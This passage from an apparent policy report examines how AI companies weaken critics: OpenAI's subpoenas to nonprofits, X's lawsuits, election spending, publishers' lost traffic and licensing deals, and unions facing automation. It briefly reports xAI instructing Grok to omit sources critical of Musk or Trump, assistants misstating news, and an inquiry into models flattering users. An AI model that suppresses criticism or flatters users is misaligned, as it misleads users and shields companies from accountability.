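Encode kept its documents because American procedure lets someone who receives a subpoena object, and the sender then has to persuade a judge to enforce it. This protection helps people who know the rule and can pay a lawyer. If one employee had to spend a month searching old emails, Encode would lose a third of its full-time staff for that month. The same work would be a negligible expense for OpenAI, which was then worth about $500 billion.

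A subpoena can also scare off sources even if it produces no documents. An OpenAI engineer who reads that the company has demanded a nonprofit's correspondence may decide not to write to that nonprofit, because she can't know in advance whether its objection to the subpoena will succeed.

Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover The Midas Project because of news coverage of the subpoena. Without insurance, a small group that publishes accusations against rich companies could go bankrupt defending one libel suit, even if it won. Only Johnston's account supports this, and nothing shows that OpenAI intended the refusals. OpenAI also has trouble getting insurance. It had secured only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, but it could consider setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion from investors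 instead.

The subpoenas did not silence the two best-known recipients. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and Calvin publicly supported the criticism. Calvin had talked to the *San Francisco Standard* about his subpoena in September 2025, but he held back much of the detail until the governor had signed the bill, because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from it. These two cases are weak evidence about other groups, because the news would not report a group's decision never to criticise OpenAI.

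OpenAI's foundation may also make charities cautious. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board, and that the subpoenas, among other things, have unsettled other nonprofit leaders. A charity that hopes for a grant from a foundation with about $130 billion has a reason not to criticize OpenAI, even if nobody has threatened it.

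AI played no known part in any of this. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, worries that OpenAI will soon have exclusive use of large numbers of AI lawyers, and that the side with more computing power could win court cases. Software could make a long list of demands cheaper to write. It could also help a nonprofit search its files, but the nonprofit would probably not want to upload its sources' messages to software run by the company demanding them.

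### Should critics have to disclose their funders?

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. This is a serious argument, because the officials reviewing OpenAI's restructuring would have wanted to know if Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against it, just as they would about a health charity funded by a tobacco company. Kwon added that subpoenas are routine, and that lawyers start with broad wording and negotiate it down.

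Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, replied that Encode's brief already said who had funded it. He also named three other groups that had received subpoenas without filing any brief in Musk's case. All four had campaigned against the restructuring. Page isn't neutral, since he had worked with several of them, but OpenAI could have disputed these facts. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered such cases for twenty years and had never heard of a company doing this. He thought aggressive lawyers might have acted without much supervision. Kwon's defence makes it harder to dismiss the episode as an oversight, since he stood by the requests after the company had reviewed them.

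American law gives advocacy groups some right to keep their supporters private. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because members could then lose their jobs or face violence. The same principle can protect an industry front group, so privacy has a real downside too. But OpenAI could have investigated Musk's influence by asking about money from Musk and contact with him, without requesting every message about SB 53.

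OpenAI has itself objected to broad demands for evidence. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls the newspaper's demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations an invasion of users' privacy. OpenAI fought the demand in court and complied after a judge ruled on its appeal. A company with many lawyers can contest a demand until a judge decides how much the other side may see, while a group with three employees may have to give in earlier.

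### X's lawsuits against its critics

Musk has also gone to court against critics of X, his social media company, which merged with xAI in 2025. The suits began before the merger and concern advertising and hate speech, but they are examples of a rich company going beyond subpoenas and suing its critics.

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hateful posts on the site. X claimed the centre had broken the site's terms by collecting posts automatically and had improperly obtained data from another company. It did not sue for defamation, which would have made the accuracy of the reports the main issue. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, and wrote that it was about punishing the centre for its speech. He relied partly on a California law that lets judges throw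 out such suits early and makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's lawyers. X appealed.

Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, fared much worse. In November 2023 it reported that large companies' advertisements had appeared on X beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued within days for interference with its contracts and for disparagement. It argued that Media Matters had produced the pairings artificially by following only extremists and big brands and refreshing the page until the advertisements appeared. That criticism may have some force, because an ordinary user would rarely have seen those pairings. X filed the suit in Fort Worth, Texas, although neither organisation had its headquarters there. Federal courts in Texas do not apply the Texas law against suits that target speech, and in August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

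Media Matters had already laid off more than a dozen people by then. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that it had run up about $15 million in legal fees fighting Musk and officials allied to President Trump, and had considered closing. The Texas judge had also ordered it to hand over information about its donors, until an appeals court halted the order. California law let the Center for Countering Digital Hate get its case dismissed early, while Media Matters spent millions before any trial. The facts and the judges probably contributed to the difference too, but a company that can choose where to sue can pick a court where its critic has less legal protection.

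A group facing a lawsuit can also close before a judge considers the case. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers over a small project that helped brands avoid harmful content. The federation shut the project down two days later and said the allegations had drained its resources.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Critics need legislators to act on their findings, and AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence who gets elected. Leading the Future, a political committee, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Federal filings show that the Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025, as individuals rather than on OpenAI's behalf. Mowshowitz says the committee opposes any regulation of AI, while the committee says it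 wants one national set of rules.

Meta also committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Voters therefore heard from groups funded by the AI industry on both sides, though the side that wanted lighter rules had much more money.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Its early advertisements attacked his past work for the software company Palantir and hardly mentioned AI safety. Legislators in other states could still see that sponsoring such a bill might make them targets too.

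The early results were mixed. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, Leading the Future supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a committee partly funded by Anthropic spent about $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. These races show little about the money's effect, because all three candidates had served in Congress and were already well known.

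### Investigations and whistleblower law

AI companies have received subpoenas too. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI about advertising, health data, children and its models' tendency to flatter users, as Lyn (2026) reports from *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. Florida had sued the company and Altman earlier that month, and eight states sued on 14 October, claiming that OpenAI had misled users about ChatGPT's safety.

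Most state attorneys general win their jobs in separate elections, and any one of them can sue without waiting for the others. A company that wanted to stop them all would have to stop each one, much as the politician in Besley and Prat's model has to silence every newspaper. This makes the attorneys general a strong check on harm to consumers, but they have less reason to act when a company wears down a nonprofit, because few voters will have heard of it.

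The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Curi's source said the agency planned to make senior executives testify and later to send demands to outside AI organisations. If those organisations include evaluators, the evaluators will also have to pay for lawyers. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over AI safety incidents*, notes that the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The pressure could therefore ease if the White House changed its position. The FTC has also used such a demand against Media Matters, a critic of a technology company, which it investigated in 2025. A judge blocked that demand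 as probable retaliation for the group's reporting.

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, depends less on any one official's attitude. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which critics can then hold them to. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards applied only to models that could work on their own for long periods, and that this one couldn't, although it admitted that it had no definitive test. It did not dispute that the framework mattered. In 2025, OpenAI had tried to narrow the bill by asking California to accept companies' federal or European commitments instead. In August 2026, it asked the state to add to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

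The law also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. An agreement like the one OpenAI had in 2024 could no longer stop them. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These provisions do not protect an engineer on another team, or a safety researcher who takes the same evidence to a newspaper or a group such as Encode.

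## News publishers that depend on AI companies

A newspaper that receives evidence from inside an AI company can do little with it unless the paper has readers and can pay its staff. AI companies increasingly affect both. Their assistants answer questions that used to send readers to news sites, and some of the companies pay publishers for articles. A few AI companies, or people with large stakes in them, also own news outlets.

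### Readers who no longer arrive

In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries above the usual search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* measured what people did after seeing one. Pew recruited 900 American adults who agreed to install an app that recorded the pages they visited. It collected 68,879 different Google searches from March 2025 and ran them again in April, when about 18% of them produced a summary.

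| What the user did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link inside the summary | 1% | – |
| Stopped browsing | 26% | 16% |

Some of this difference probably comes from the searches themselves. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who type a newspaper's name usually want to visit its site, but someone who asks how tall a mountain is may never have meant to click on anything. Pew recorded the results by running the searches again weeks later, so some users may have seen a different page. The study also covers the whole web, and only 5% of the links in either kind of result went to news sites.

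Google rejected the study as flawed and its searches as unrepresentative. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks to websites had stayed fairly stable over the past year, but she published no figures. That could be true even if newspapers were losing readers, because other sites might have gained clicks. Search Engine Roundtable complains that Google could show site owners how summaries affect their clicks but has repeatedly declined to. Google could settle most of the argument by switching the summaries off for a random group of users and publishing the results.

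Figures from news sites are consistent with Pew's. Page views from Google searches fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 at sites that the analytics company Chartbeat measures, according to TheWrap's *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* Over two years, sites with small audiences lost 60% of these views and larger ones lost 22%. TheWrap adds that AI isn't the only cause. The small sites losing the largest share of these views may be the only ones covering their town councils.

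Chatbots send publishers even fewer readers than search engines do. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, 4% of people across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. The gap is partly because fewer people get news from chatbots.

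Readers who don't click through to the original article have to trust the assistant's version. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries ask ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The journalists asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, then graded about 3,000 answers. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major errors of fact in 20%. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

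Current models are much more capable, so these error rates are probably out of date. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because they want AI companies to give them more control over their work. But better models may not remove one problem found in the test, which is that a newspaper can't see or correct a mistake that an assistant attributes to it in a private conversation, as it could with an error on its own website.

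### Who has a licence, and for how much

Rob Kelly, who tracks agreements between publishers and AI companies, had logged 99 of them by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Early deals mostly let developers train models on old articles. Newer ones tend to let assistants find articles and write answers from them when people ask about today's news. Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* describes several of these deals, and Press Gazette keeps a running list. Few publishers disclose their terms, so the amounts below mostly come from press reports.

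| Publisher | AI company | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal* | OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years, partly as credit for using OpenAI's products |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| People Inc. | Meta | A flat fee for unlimited access; amount not public |
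| Reach, owner of the *Mirror* and the *Express* | Amazon | Payment according to use |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Amazon and Meta | Several years each; amounts not public |
| CNN, the *Financial Times*, Axios and others | Google | Payment for more than 400 publications; amounts not public |

Anthropic was the last large AI developer to sign a paid licence with a news publisher. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company signed its first, with the Associated Press, in November 2026.

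Other publishers have sued. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, but by May 2026 the case had set no precedent on whether developers may train on articles without paying, according to Press Gazette. Dow Jones, the *New York Post* and CNN have sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. A publisher may sue one AI company and sign a deal with another, as the Columbia Journalism Review points out. CNN sells its work to Google and Meta while its case against Perplexity continues, which suggests that publishers often sue to get paid rather than to stop AI companies from using their work altogether.

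AI companies tend to pay the publishers that need the money least. A former Google executive told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Google's programme is much broader and includes regional papers, but a small news site that has lost most of its search traffic still has little to bargain with.

### Do licensed outlets go easier on AI companies?

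There is good evidence that income from advertisers can affect coverage. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, found that American newspapers gave less coverage to a manufacturer's car recalls when it had advertised more with them. Whether AI licences have a similar effect is unknown. Szeidl and Szucs's work on Hungary suggests a good way to test this. Researchers could count each outlet's articles about a developer's failures before and after the outlet signs a licence, then compare the change with that at similar outlets without one.

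The best-known examples go against the suspicion that these publishers avoid damaging stories about AI companies. In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI, even though the paper's parent company, as Lyn notes, licenses content to OpenAI. Vox published Kelsey Piper's reports on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024. Its owner, Vox Media, announced a licence with OpenAI a week after the second report, so the two companies were presumably already negotiating when the stories ran.

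Offending OpenAI would probably hurt both outlets less than it would hurt many others. News Corp has revenue of more than $8 billion a year, and its licences with OpenAI and Meta together bring in at most slightly over 1% of that. They make up a larger share of its profit, because selling the same articles again costs very little. A regional publisher that used a licence to cover a tenth of its payroll would have much more reason to worry about renewal. If it dropped a story for that reason, outsiders would probably never find out.

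### Outlets that AI companies and their owners hold

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it had bought TBPN, a talk show that streams live for three hours every weekday. PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* puts the price in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The show had only about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 YouTube subscribers, but its audience included many founders, investors and executives, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026). Its hosts came from technology start-ups and their interviews were mostly friendly, so OpenAI did not buy a newsroom that had been investigating it.

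OpenAI promised that TBPN's hosts would still choose their own guests and make their own editorial decisions. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect them to go any easier on the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). But the hosts now report to Chris Lehane, who directs OpenAI's political strategy, and OpenAI also wants their help with its own communications. Their independence therefore depends on their employer keeping its promise. The historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR that viewers may take the show less seriously if it looks like company publicity. That gives OpenAI some reason to keep the promise.

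| Outlet | Owner | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| TBPN | OpenAI | The owner develops AI models |
| X | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | The same company develops Grok |
| *The Washington Post* | Jeff Bezos | He founded Amazon, which develops AI models |
| *Time* | Marc Benioff | He co-founded Salesforce, which sells AI software |
| CNN and CBS News | Paramount Skydance, which David Ellison runs | His father co-founded Oracle, which supplies computing power to OpenAI |

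These connections vary. Bezos bought the *Post* in 2013, long before AI was a large part of Amazon's business, and Ellison's company gained CNN as part of a large film and television merger. But owners do sometimes intervene. In October 2024 Bezos stopped the *Post* from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and more than 250,000 subscribers reportedly cancelled. That decision had no known connection with AI, but it shows that an owner can overrule editors and lose subscribers as a result.

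### Many newspapers behind a few assistants

Vladimiro Montesinos had to pay every widely watched channel in Peru because any one of them could have broken the story. That protection depends on each outlet reaching the public by itself. If most people got their news through three AI assistants, anyone who wanted to bury a story would only have to influence the three companies that run them, however many newspapers had printed it. An AI company with a scandal of its own could instruct its assistant to leave the story out without paying anybody, although rival companies would have a commercial reason to let their assistants include it.

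Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. Users caught it quickly because Grok would reveal its instructions when asked. A preference trained into the model would have been much harder to find, because assistants word their answers differently each time and no one outside the company sees more than a fraction of them.

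Most people still don't get their news this way. Many go straight to a news site or watch television, and a story can also spread through friends and social media. Google's search engine is the more immediate concern, because publishers already depend on it and it now writes answers as well as listing links.

The evidence on lost readers mostly describes commercial decline. Google has an obvious reason to keep users on its own pages, and Pew's and Chartbeat's figures contain no evidence that it set out to punish critical newspapers. The decline can also happen without the harm that Hartzog and Silbey expect when journalists use AI, since a newsroom that never used it could lose the same readers.

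There is also evidence of deliberate pressure over money. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 to avoid a law that would have made it pay publishers. Greatreporter's *European Publishers Council files formal antitrust complaint against Google* (2026) explains that European publishers accuse Google of making them accept AI summaries to stay visible in search. Such pressure affects every publisher, whatever it prints. The evidence that AI companies use traffic or licences to punish particular stories is much weaker, and the Grok instruction is a better example of suppressing criticism than of pressuring a newspaper. But a publisher that has already lost a third of its search traffic would find deliberate pressure harder to resist.

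### Attempts to restore publishers' leverage

Britain has gone furthest in letting publishers refuse to have their work used in AI features. The *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), an order by the country's competition authority, the CMA, requires Google to let publishers withhold articles from its AI features while staying in ordinary search. Within search, a publisher can do this page by page, and Google may not rank it lower for doing so. Google must also credit sources clearly and give publishers detailed data on how users engage with their work in AI features. The order doesn't set a price, but the CMA says it may take further steps if publishers still don't get a fair exchange.

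| Place | Measure | Latest reported status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Right to opt out of Google's AI features without losing search ranking | Order made on 3 June |
| European Union | Investigation into Google's use of publishers' work for AI | Open since December 2025; fines could reach 10% of global revenue |
| European Union | Copyright case over Gemini's use of news articles | Court's adviser partly backed publishers in November; ruling pending |
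| France | Request that the competition authority make Google pay | Filed by August |
| Turkey | Investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode | Open, with temporary protection for publishers |
| United States | Penske Media's lawsuit over Google's AI summaries | Dismissed on 1 October; Penske may refile |
| Australia | Levy on large search and social media companies | In force since 27 August |

The European Commission spent the summer asking publishers whether Google's new opt-out was useful to them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. In October, five French publishers' groups sent the Commission further evidence from the 22 July launch of AI Overviews in France, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. Turkey's competition authority acted faster, ordering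 temporary measures that should let publishers refuse AI uses of their work without losing visibility elsewhere on Google, and make contract terms reflect the value of that work, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish competition body probes Google over AI features in search*.

A publisher that opts out alone may lose readers to a competitor. If one newspaper withholds its report of a scandal, Google can summarise another site's account of the same facts. Copyright won't prevent this. According to Business Standard's *Google Gemini may infringe publishers' rights, EU court adviser says*, the adviser to the EU's highest court said that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights if it gets around a paywall or recognisably copies an article's wording, but that nobody owns the facts. Having many newspapers therefore makes a story hard to suppress but weakens each one's bargaining position. More than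 80 publishers and other members have joined a coalition to develop common ways of controlling how AI companies use their work.

The Next Web's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* explains that a large search or social media company now owes 2.5% of its Australian advertising revenue unless it signs deals with news businesses. Deals with large publishers count toward that bill at 150% of their value, and deals with smaller ones at 200%. A platform with A$1 billion in that revenue would owe A$25 million, but could cancel the bill with A$12.5 million of deals with smaller publishers. It needs at least eight deals, and no single deal can cancel more than a quarter of what it owes. Under the previous law, Meta could avoid paying by dropping news, but it owes the new levy whether or not it carries news.

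The scheme leaves out companies that only develop AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also lets each platform choose which publishers to sign with, much as Hungary's state-owned firms could choose where to advertise. A platform could give deals to eight friendly publishers and none to a persistent critic. Any levy the platform still owed would go into a public fund for journalism, and the critic could apply there, provided the government kept its own preferences out of the payments.

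## Unions and employees when their work can be automated

A union that withholds its members' work from an employer, like a publisher that withholds its articles from an AI company, has little leverage if the other side can get the same thing elsewhere. Employers have long tried to keep operating during strikes by stockpiling goods or having managers do the strikers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give employers a much better way to keep operating.

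### What a strike costs the employer

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows the effect. Let V be the value of what a business produces in a day, and s the share of it that can continue without the strikers:

**daily loss = (1 − s) × V**

Suppose an employer would lose V = $10 million a day if a strike stopped all work. If a tenth of the work can continue (s = 0.1), the employer loses $9 million a day. If software can keep four-fifths of it going (s = 0.8), the loss falls to $2 million a day. Suppose also that the strikers want a pay rise that would cost $30 million. Without the software, the employer's losses exceed that amount by the end of the fourth day. With it, they take fifteen days to reach $30 million, and the strikers go without wages throughout.

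In a real strike, s may fall over time, because customers who leave may not come back and machines break down when nobody is there to fix them. The employer also saves the strikers' wages. Even so, a union can lose most of its leverage while all its members still have jobs, because its leverage depends on how much work the employer could get done without them.

Economists have studied the threat of automation mainly through its effect on pay. *Automation, Bargaining Power* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) models an economy in which firms and workers take time to find each other and firms can choose to automate. A firm that could automate a job has less to lose if wage talks fail, so it can offer lower pay. The threat grows in booms, when workers would normally win their largest raises, so wages fluctuate less and unemployment fluctuates more than they otherwise would. An earlier version, *Robots or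 Workers?*, estimated the model from American data and found the effect large enough to explain much of the fluctuation in unemployment and vacancies.

This model could fit the data and still be wrong about the cause, and it covers wage bargaining in general, not strikes. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, studied wages more directly, using a large American household survey and an index of how easily each job could be automated. He found that the threat of automation lowered wages even where firms hadn't adopted the technology, and lowered them more in labour markets with more union members, perhaps because workers there had more to lose. His paper is unpublished, and jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, which would weaken workers' bargaining position too. All this research began before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect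 is on office workers today.

### Moderators in Nairobi

An employer can raise s without AI by hiring a contractor and replacing it if its workers organise. Workers in Nairobi who removed violent posts from Facebook say this happened to them.

The moderators worked for Sama, a San Francisco company. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes Sama as the middleman for most of Facebook's moderation in Africa. Meta, which owns Facebook, had announced the Nairobi centre in 2019. The moderators watched murders and child abuse for hours at a time. Sama also had Kenyan staff label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that these workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts.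 OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care.

In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, organised more than a hundred colleagues to demand better pay and conditions, and they threatened to strike. Sama dismissed him and, according to *Time*, told him he had put its relationship with its client, Meta, at great risk. The demands therefore threatened Sama's business, because Meta could go elsewhere even though it had no employment contract with any of the moderators. Motaung sued both companies in May 2022.

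In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and announced it would close the moderation centre. Meta's work in Nairobi went to Majorel, a contractor from Luxembourg. BHRRC's *Kenya*, a case history from a group that tracks companies' human rights records, reports that none of the former Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview. Their lawyers claim Meta told Majorel not to hire them, and that the closure was punishment for organising. Meta and Sama called the closure a redundancy. Some moderators were migrants who said that without their jobs they would have to leave Kenya, and so lose their chance to go to court.

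If the lawyers are right, the change of contractor allowed the work to continue without the people who might have refused to do it, as automation does in the illustration. AI played no known part in the change, although some of the workers had helped to build AI.

The workers organised again anyway. In May 2023 more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed what BHRRC calls Africa's first content moderators' union. An established Kenyan union, the Communications Workers' Union, supported them. Chinese workers could not lawfully have done this outside the official federation. But a union needs an employer to bargain with, and the company that sets the terms of the work can say it employs none of the members.

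Meta similarly argued in court that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that hadn't employed the moderators. A labour court rejected this in 2023 and temporarily suspended the dismissals. Settlement talks collapsed that October. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal agreed that Meta could face trial, but it did not uphold the order suspending the dismissals and keeping the moderators on their salaries, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The moderators therefore lost income that would have helped them wait for a verdict.

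The former Facebook moderators' case was still undecided in late 2026. The labour court postponed a ruling in February, and in April it ordered a Meta director to answer questions about her written evidence. allAfrica's *Kenya* quotes a moderator who said that for most of them "the situation is deteriorating" without mental health care. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the case returned to court on 19 October, with the claims of union-busting, forced labour and unfair dismissal still unproven. The group wants $1.6 billion. Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support.

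### A law about who answers for outsourced workers

Less than two months after the appeal ruling, a bill in Kenya's Senate addressed who is responsible for outsourced workers. As originally worded, *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Kenya Gazette, 2024) would make an outsourcing company "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" under the employment contract, and the company could not defend itself by saying that somebody else benefited from the work.

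This would help workers in one way, because Sama could no longer refer them to Meta. The original clause doesn't expressly prevent a claim against Meta, but it gives Meta a much better argument that the law has already named the responsible party. A contractor may also not have the money to pay. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that the version parliament passed in effect frees companies such as Meta from liability. Workers' groups wanted any company that controls or benefits from the work to be liable as well, while business associations wanted responsibility to stay mostly with the contractor.

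In December 2024, President William Ruto said openly that Sama had asked for his help with the lawsuits. He announced that "we have changed the law" and promised that nobody would sue the company again, according to Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026). Parliament had not yet passed the bill, and its wording made contractors such as Sama easier to sue. The bill's sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, defended it as necessary for Kenya to compete for outsourcing work, The Standard reported. Kenya needs jobs, and a client that fears lawsuits can go to another country. The government is a weak protector of these workers because it is trying to attract the same clients as Sama.

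The High Court dismissed a petition against the bill as premature in June 2026, as Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August. It still needed Ruto's signature in late September, and allAfrica's list of the six bills he signed on 26 November does not include it.

Sama had moved from moderation to labelling data for AI, partly for Meta. In April 2026 it gave notice of layoffs affecting 1,108 people after Meta ended a major contract, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). The layoffs show how little a union at Sama could have bargained over, since Meta could eliminate the jobs by ending the contract. They aren't evidence that AI had replaced the labellers, because Sama attributed them to the lost contract.

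### Unions that won limits on AI

American screenwriters, actors and dockworkers had what the moderators lacked, a recognised union and a contract with the companies that needed their work.

| Union | Length of strike | What it won on AI or automation |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America | 148 days in 2023 | Studios can't count AI text as a writer's work or make writers use AI, and must tell writers when they hand over AI material |
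| SAG-AFTRA (actors) | 118 days in 2023 | Studios need an actor's consent to make and use a digital copy, and usually have to pay |
| International Longshoremen's Association (East and Gulf Coast dockworkers) | Three days in October 2024 | Ports can't use fully automated equipment, and reportedly have to add workers when they add semi-automated cranes |

The dockworkers ratified their contract in February 2025, and it runs until 2030. They stopped work for only three days because a closed port loses business at once, and shops and factories far inland soon start to complain. Film studios, by contrast, could keep releasing finished films for months during a strike. The dockworkers also had a kind of help that few unions can expect, because President-elect Trump publicly backed them in December 2024, a month before they reached their agreement on automation.

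The writers probably won more by striking early than they would have if they had waited until a model could write a decent first draft. In 2023 no AI could write a script that a studio would want to film, so s was low and the studios could not use AI to replace the strikers. American law allows employers to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay, but employers still have to find them.

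The writers' contract still lets studios use AI, and it doesn't settle whether a studio can train a model on old scripts. The actors' protection is also weaker for synthetic performers that aren't based on a particular person, since the studio only has to notify the union and bargain over payment. Both contracts expired in 2026. Before that year's talks, the actors' union suggested a fee that studios would pay when they used a synthetic performer. People in the industry called it the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Such a fee would make replacing actors less profitable without forbidding it, and the union wouldn't have to detect and fight every use.

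These clauses keep s low by agreement. The employer may own a crane that could run itself but has promised not to use it that way. The promise lasts only as long as the contract. When it expires, the union has to bargain again, and by then the machines may be able to do more of the work. Federal employees' unions in the United States have a further problem, because their employer can also change the rules on bargaining. Limits on automation also cost other people money. Importers pay for slow ports and pass some of that cost on to their customers.

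### Employees of AI developers

Most of the engineers who build AI models have no union, but they have been very hard to replace. In 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards it promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, so the protest had much less effect on Project Maven than on Google.

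The gains at Google did not last. In April 2024 the company dismissed about fifty people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons. Employees more likely lost influence because of the many layoffs at technology companies since 2022 than because of AI, which was still doing a fairly small part of Google's work. After those layoffs, an engineer who lost her job over a protest could no longer count on quickly getting a better offer.

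OpenAI's staff once overruled its board. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs for all of them. Almost nothing at OpenAI could have continued without them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

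The staff showed extraordinary leverage, but they used it against a check on the chief executive, since the board existed partly so that it could dismiss him. Many employees also stood to make a great deal of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. People who can refuse orders help keep institutions independent, but they may refuse for reasons unrelated to accountability.

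A union could make such refusals less dependent on a crisis and support the members who made them. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its promise about weapons and had ties to the Israeli military. Three hundred of DeepMind's roughly 2,000 staff in Britain could delay some projects, but they probably couldn't stop the company's research.

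In July 2026 AI company staff also made their case in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff who sign a letter keep working, so its influence depends on what readers think the signatories might do next, or on whether legislators and reporters take it up. The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the attack on Hugging Face in the same month, which gave the companies their own reasons to be careful. Signing a letter is also easier than revealing what happens inside a company, especially where exit agreements like OpenAI's old ones put people's savings at risk.

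### When the models do more of the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

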